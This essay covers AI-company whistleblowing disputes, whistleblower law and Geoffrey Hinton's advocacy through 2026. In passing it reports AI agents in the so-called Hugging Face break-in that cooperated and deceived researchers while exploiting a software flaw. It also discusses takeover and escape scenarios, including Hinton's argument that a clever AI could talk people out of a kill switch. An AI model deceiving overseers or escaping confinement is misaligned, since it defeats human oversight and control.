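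Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves more fully in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

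OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with METR. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But the company did not identify the information involved, the rule it said they broke or the recipient.

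Later that month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had worked on the investigation with METR. On 29 October, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and wanted answers by 13 November.

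The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them out of habit, and they delete the record that would show which it was. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who gives its secrets to outsiders, even someone who works on safety. But OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and had made Korbak the contact, so it ought to be able to explain what he did wrong without revealing the secret.

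Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the vagueness matters because employees who don't know why three colleagues lost their jobs have reason to avoid outside evaluators altogether, including in conversations the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are already afraid to speak. Korbak's group has a stake in the matter and gives no numbers, but one would expect such fear.

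In 2024, OpenAI had also fired two researchers connected with safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that OpenAI had also objected to a security memo he had sent to board members. In both years, the company and the researchers disagreed about when ordinary consultation with outsiders becomes leaking.

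### What whistleblower law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, or making contracts that prevent such reports. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger", or that it has broken the act. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

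SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not warnings to a newspaper. Hinton's warnings would have met almost none of the act's conditions, because he spoke to the public about AI in general, had no particular incident to report and did not work on managing such risks at Google. Korbak and Balesni probably had jobs that qualified, but the act would not obviously cover what they told METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

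US senators from both parties, led by Chuck Grassley, proposed a broader law in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. They would not have to show that the company had broken a law. But the bill too is written for reports to regulators, Congress or managers, and its requirement that a danger be specific would exclude most of what Hinton said.

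The European Union's rules come closer to protecting public speech. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects people who go to the press if official channels have failed or the danger to the public is imminent. But they must be reporting a breach, and a company can build a dangerous system without committing one.

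Legislators have good reason to require whistleblowers to identify specific dangers. If a law protected every general opinion about AI, employers would be unable to discipline staff for almost anything they said in public, and it would be hard to decide which opinions counted. California law therefore gives some protection to a researcher who has documents about a particular hazard, but very little to one who has carefully concluded that the whole enterprise is reckless.

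### Warnings from people who stayed

Many employees of AI companies have nonetheless warned publicly about AI risk. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a comment about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Executives had also signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, but this time hundreds of ordinary staff signed too, including 394 at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues' count.

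In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed him (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems with human intentions, and that he was not speaking for the company.

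These statements are at least as alarming as anything Hinton said in May 2023, and the researchers who made them kept their jobs. So by 2026, a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic could warn about existential risk in general terms without resigning. Such a warning does an employer fairly little harm when it blames competition among all the companies and asks the government to act. Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's missing plan was more pointed, but Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about safety, and may tolerate more criticism of this kind than other companies would. The disputes that ended in dismissal concerned particular documents, emails and conversations with outsiders.

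Marks's disclaimer and the similar one on *Pacing the Frontier*, where all comments are in a personal capacity, are meant to counter the public's tendency to assume that employees speak for their company. They probably work only in part. When executives who are raising billions of dollars say their product might end the world, some listeners take it as advertising for the product's power. Coxon felt the need to insist that it was not "a marketing stunt".

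Employees who stay also keep up with unreleased models, whereas a former employee's knowledge of them goes out of date within months. Constantin reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Nobody outside the company could have given that warning, but it went unheeded, so inside knowledge does not guarantee influence. Hinton lost little by giving up this access because his argument rested on how digital networks learn, which he could explain just as well after leaving.

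### Silence that nobody can count

Self-censorship among researchers who stay is hard to measure because it leaves no trace. If ten of a company's 200 researchers publicly criticised its safety work, outsiders could not tell whether those ten were the only ones worried or whether another 90 were worried but kept quiet.

People who resign in protest are a poor guide to the views of those who stay, because they are likely to be more alarmed or better able to afford to leave. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still held equity in OpenAI. A colleague with the same fears and no other shares might well have waited the two months, or stayed permanently in the hope of improving things from inside.

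Researchers may also stay silent because they have no criticism to make. Hilton, who gave up his right to criticise OpenAI to keep his equity, wrote that he had not been planning to criticise it. Counting everyone who signed such an agreement would therefore exaggerate how much criticism it suppressed. The five former OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter by name did so less than two weeks after the company began releasing people from the agreement. That timing suggests that the agreements had suppressed some criticism, but Kokotajlo, the best known of the five, had never signed one.

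Marks gave some indication of private opinion when he wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, but this is one insider's impression. Surveying staff anonymously would give better evidence if the questions covered whether they had withheld a concern about their employer in the past year, and whether a contract, a reviewer, fear, loyalty or money had stopped them. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, but that survey covered what researchers believed and not what they had kept to themselves.

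## Hinton's public campaign and its influence on other senior researchers

Hinton said he was getting a request to talk every two minutes in the week he left Google. Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, reports that the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk all wanted his advice. Hinton told the *Guardian* that he was "not a policy guy" and wished he had an answer as simple as telling people to stop burning carbon. At EmTech, he said he was not sure there was a solution, according to the Associated Press's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*.

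Three years later, Hinton had backed a California AI safety bill, a ban on superintelligence and a slowdown in AI development, and he was privately briefing US senators.

### From no policy to a ban

Hinton did not sign the best-known proposal of early 2023, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter in March, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Hinton was still at Google then, but he did not take up the idea after leaving either. At EmTech he said that stopping might be sensible but that it was naive to expect it to happen. As he predicted, the companies went on training larger models, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in 2025.

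The first joint appeal Hinton signed after resigning was the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name came first and Yoshua Bengio's second, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement proposes no law or limit. This suited Hinton, who had no policy to recommend, and let competing companies agree to it.

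The statement drew attention quickly, but action was slow to follow. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". In April 2026, Sanders cited the same statement and complained that the US Senate had still held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*.

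In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote a letter supporting California's SB 1047, which would have made companies assess the risks of any model that cost more than $100 million to train. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and a year later California passed the narrower SB 53. Hinton also signed joint statements with Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, at the Beijing and Venice meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

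Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made modern machine learning possible. In his Nobel banquet speech, he warned that companies seeking short-term profits would not put safety first. That December he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, and said that only government regulation could make the big companies do more safety research. In May 2023 he had told PBS that the researchers building the systems were best placed to control them, but by December 2024 he doubted that their employers would let them do enough.

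In October 2025 he and Bengio signed another statement from the Future of Life Institute, this one calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* correctly describes the statement as a call to prohibit superintelligence, but SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) describes a suspension of work on AGI. A ban on AGI would cover systems much closer to those already on sale.

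In 2023 Hinton thought a six-month pause was unrealistic, but in 2025 he asked for an open-ended ban. He may have decided that a demand can be worth making even when nobody is likely to meet it. The two proposals also had different targets. The 2023 letter would have stopped all training above a certain level at once, whereas the 2025 statement left companies free to develop AI that falls short of superintelligence.

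### The autumn of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) describes the three steps Amodei proposed. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of its own risk teams. Leading companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast capabilities advance. Governments would need to waive antitrust law to allow this. The last step would be coordination with authoritarian governments.

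Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that Amodei's warning was sensible. He said that nobody knows whether people can control systems cleverer than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build them before finding out.

Two days later he spoke to senators of both parties at a private briefing convened by Sanders. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to regulate AI, according to International Business Times' *The 'Godfather of AI' Warns Time Is Running Out For Congress* (2026). He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed down.

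Congress passed nothing as a result. On the morning of the briefing, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window for acting before the November midterms was "essentially shut". That same week, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill giving the government power to shut down dangerous AI systems, but a single objection from another Republican stopped it. *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Hinton told CNN a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, which fits his old argument that a cleverer machine would talk people out of using one.

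On 23 September Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). It had not become law by early December. The briefing cannot have prompted the bill, because Sanders had announced it on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

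Hinton gave the fullest version of his current position to *The Atlantic* on 24 September. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he called a slowdown by the companies better than nothing but insufficient, and wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models. He said the argument senators liked compared this testing to the US Food and Drug Administration's safety checks on medicines. He also said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

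That last comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest, because he had asked for both a ban and a slowdown, and each is a brake. The most charitable reading is that he wants ordinary AI development steered by testing and only superintelligence stopped. But eight days earlier he had told reporters "We need to slow down" without making that distinction.

His view of how to make a superintelligent system safe had also shifted. In 2023 he mostly talked about keeping control of it. By 2026 he thought the task was to make sure it never wanted to do harm, and that listing the ways it could do harm missed the point. He told *The Atlantic* that people might be safer with a more intelligent AI if its main concern were their well-being, but that today's systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they are given. He has not shown how to build an AI whose main concern is people's well-being, so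 this is a research aim that a regulator could not yet test for.

In October, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing a letter that proposed a new international organisation to write rules for confining AI models capable of hacking and to log every escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The letter is the most practical thing Hinton has signed. The Hugging Face break-in had already shown what such a failure looks like, and a record of failures would be useful even to people who think extinction is far-fetched.

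### What he has said about AI companies

Hinton's praise of Google was always qualified, because he thought any company under capitalism answers to its shareholders. In his first week after leaving, he told the *Guardian* he was a socialist who objected to private ownership of "the means of computation".

Hinton became more direct in 2025. That February, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. In the interview behind CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he said he was disappointed in the company for going back on its word. He also complained that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was already hardly any. Fortune's coverage of the interview adds his view that a race for profit may be bringing the danger closer.

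By late 2026 Hinton was also attacking politicians. According to Constantin, he called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" in the *Guardian*. Alpañés (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* that he warned *El País* about Silicon Valley's drift towards fascism.

A Google vice president could hardly have said these things. Some Google employees have publicly opposed its military work, but a senior executive could not so easily tell a national broadcaster that the company had broken its word, and insulting a sitting president could badly hurt a company that wants government contracts. Resigning clearly let Hinton say more on these subjects. It made much less difference to his warnings about extinction, which he had begun to give while still at Google and which researchers at Anthropic were making by 2026 without leaving their jobs.

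Hinton has kept some ties to the industry. He said in 2023 that he would keep his investment in Cohere, and in 2024 he became an adviser to CuspAI, a start-up that uses AI to design new materials. His other posts are mostly academic, such as chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute in Toronto. Neither Cohere nor CuspAI is known for pursuing superintelligence, so a ban on it would do them little harm and might hold back their largest competitors. He therefore has some personal interest in a ban, though there is no sign that this is why he supports one.

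### Whether the resignation moved other researchers

Hinton cannot have prompted the advocacy of Bengio and Russell, the two senior researchers who most often appear beside him. Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, and Bengio both signed the pause letter in March 2023, more than a month before Hinton resigned. So did Gary Marcus and John Hopfield, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton. Newspapers sometimes blur the order. The Press Herald wrote that Bengio had "joined" Hinton in voicing concern, then dated Bengio's signature to March in the next sentence.

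If anything, some of the influence was on Hinton himself, who had spoken out partly because a professor he respected urged him to.

The Statement on AI Risk is a better candidate for Hinton's influence, since it appeared four weeks after his resignation and was signed by many scientists who had not signed the pause letter, including Ilya Sutskever, his former student, and Demis Hassabis. The organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. Hinton, a famous scientist who had just given up his job to voice the same concern, plainly helped with that, and the organisers' decision to list him first suggests they recognised this.

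But this argument rests on timing and plausibility. The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, then at Cambridge, and the organisers' introduction does not mention the resignation. GPT-4 had come out in March and alarmed many of the same people directly, as it had Hinton. The one-sentence statement also left out the call for a pause, which had been the main objection to the pause letter. To credit Hinton, one would want signatories to say that they would have stayed silent without him, and a list of names does not show that.

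The same caution applies to people who later left AI companies for similar reasons. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it and partly to "speak more freely about the industry". His wording is very close to Hinton's, but anyone leaving a company with strict rules on speech might say the same.

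Hinton's effect on politicians is easier to trace, at least in Sanders's case. Sanders sought Hinton's advice in May 2023 and appeared with him at Georgetown University on 18 November, evidently in 2025. NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers* reports that Hinton spent much of the hour on lost jobs. Sanders then brought him to the Senate. Hinton's odds of 10 to 20 per cent have also become a common reference point. At Sanders's event in April 2026, all four panellists agreed that such warnings were not overstated, and Tegmark thought the true figure was higher.

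Even in Washington, though, Hinton was one of several people warning about AI. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), published five days before the briefing, attributes the growing calls for regulation to dire warnings from two Anthropic researchers. Lawmakers had been hearing from Hinton for three years by then. It seems that either people who work with unreleased models frightened them more, or the Hugging Face break-in had made them more willing to listen.

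### The case against deferring to him

Yann LeCun still disagrees. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was nonsense, and he has long argued that language models lack basic abilities such as planning and understanding the physical world. LeCun has also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and Hinton still answers this with his argument about sub-goals. He gave *The Atlantic* the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a very clever one would realise that its users wanted a better world to live in. Even the clever one, he said, might take control simply because that is how to get things done.

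The Hugging Face break-in gives Hinton's view some support. The agents worked together and deceived the researchers without being asked to. But people had told them to find a way to exploit a software flaw, so they were pursuing an assigned task by unwelcome means. This is far short of taking over, though Hinton expects the trouble to start this way.

LeCun and Hinton won the same Turing Award for closely related work, so the award is no reason to believe one over the other. Knowing how to train a neural network is more useful for judging what networks may soon be able to do than for estimating the odds of extinction or designing a regulator. Hinton admitted as much when he said he was not a policy guy.

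Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made the harshest version of this criticism in September 2026. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein, and he called the 10 to 20 per cent figure "not grounded on science". Huang sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so he has a large conflict of interest of his own. He also overstated the case. Hinton got one famous forecast badly wrong when he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. But many of his predictions have not come due. In a May 2023 NPR interview published by KUNC (2023), he said that AI with greater general intelligence than a person might be only five years away, which would be 2028.

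Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and with an AI takeover "you don't get a second chance". This is a good reason to take precautions under uncertainty, but only if the chance is something like 10 per cent. Eight days later *El País* quoted him as saying that he was not a doomer and thought there was a 1 per cent chance that AI "will destroy us". In September he had told ABC Radio that an honest estimate of the chance of losing control was well above 1 per cent and well below 99.

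Part of the gap may come from the question, since people could lose control of AI and survive. That does not explain the whole gap, because Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent was also for extinction. Huang is right that these figures are not measurements, and Hinton agrees. He told ABC that experts were going on instinct. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would still justify a great deal of regulation. It would be a weaker argument for a ban, which would also delay the medical advances that Hinton expects from AI.

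Critics of the Statement on AI Risk worried that the company executives who signed it were doing public relations. Regulation can also benefit a large company that can afford the paperwork. Timnit Gebru objected that the people warning about AI had invested billions of dollars in it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answered that society can manage present and future risks together. His answer addresses the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, but not the suspicion about the executives' motives.

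Hinton and the other academics who signed the 2023 statement had much less to gain commercially, and their signatures make it hard to dismiss the whole statement as marketing. The executives' signatures are weaker evidence, because they gave up nothing by signing and went on building AI. Amodei's offer of September 2026 went further because outsiders can check whether Anthropic lets evaluators in, whereas the 2023 statement asked companies for no specific action that anyone could check.
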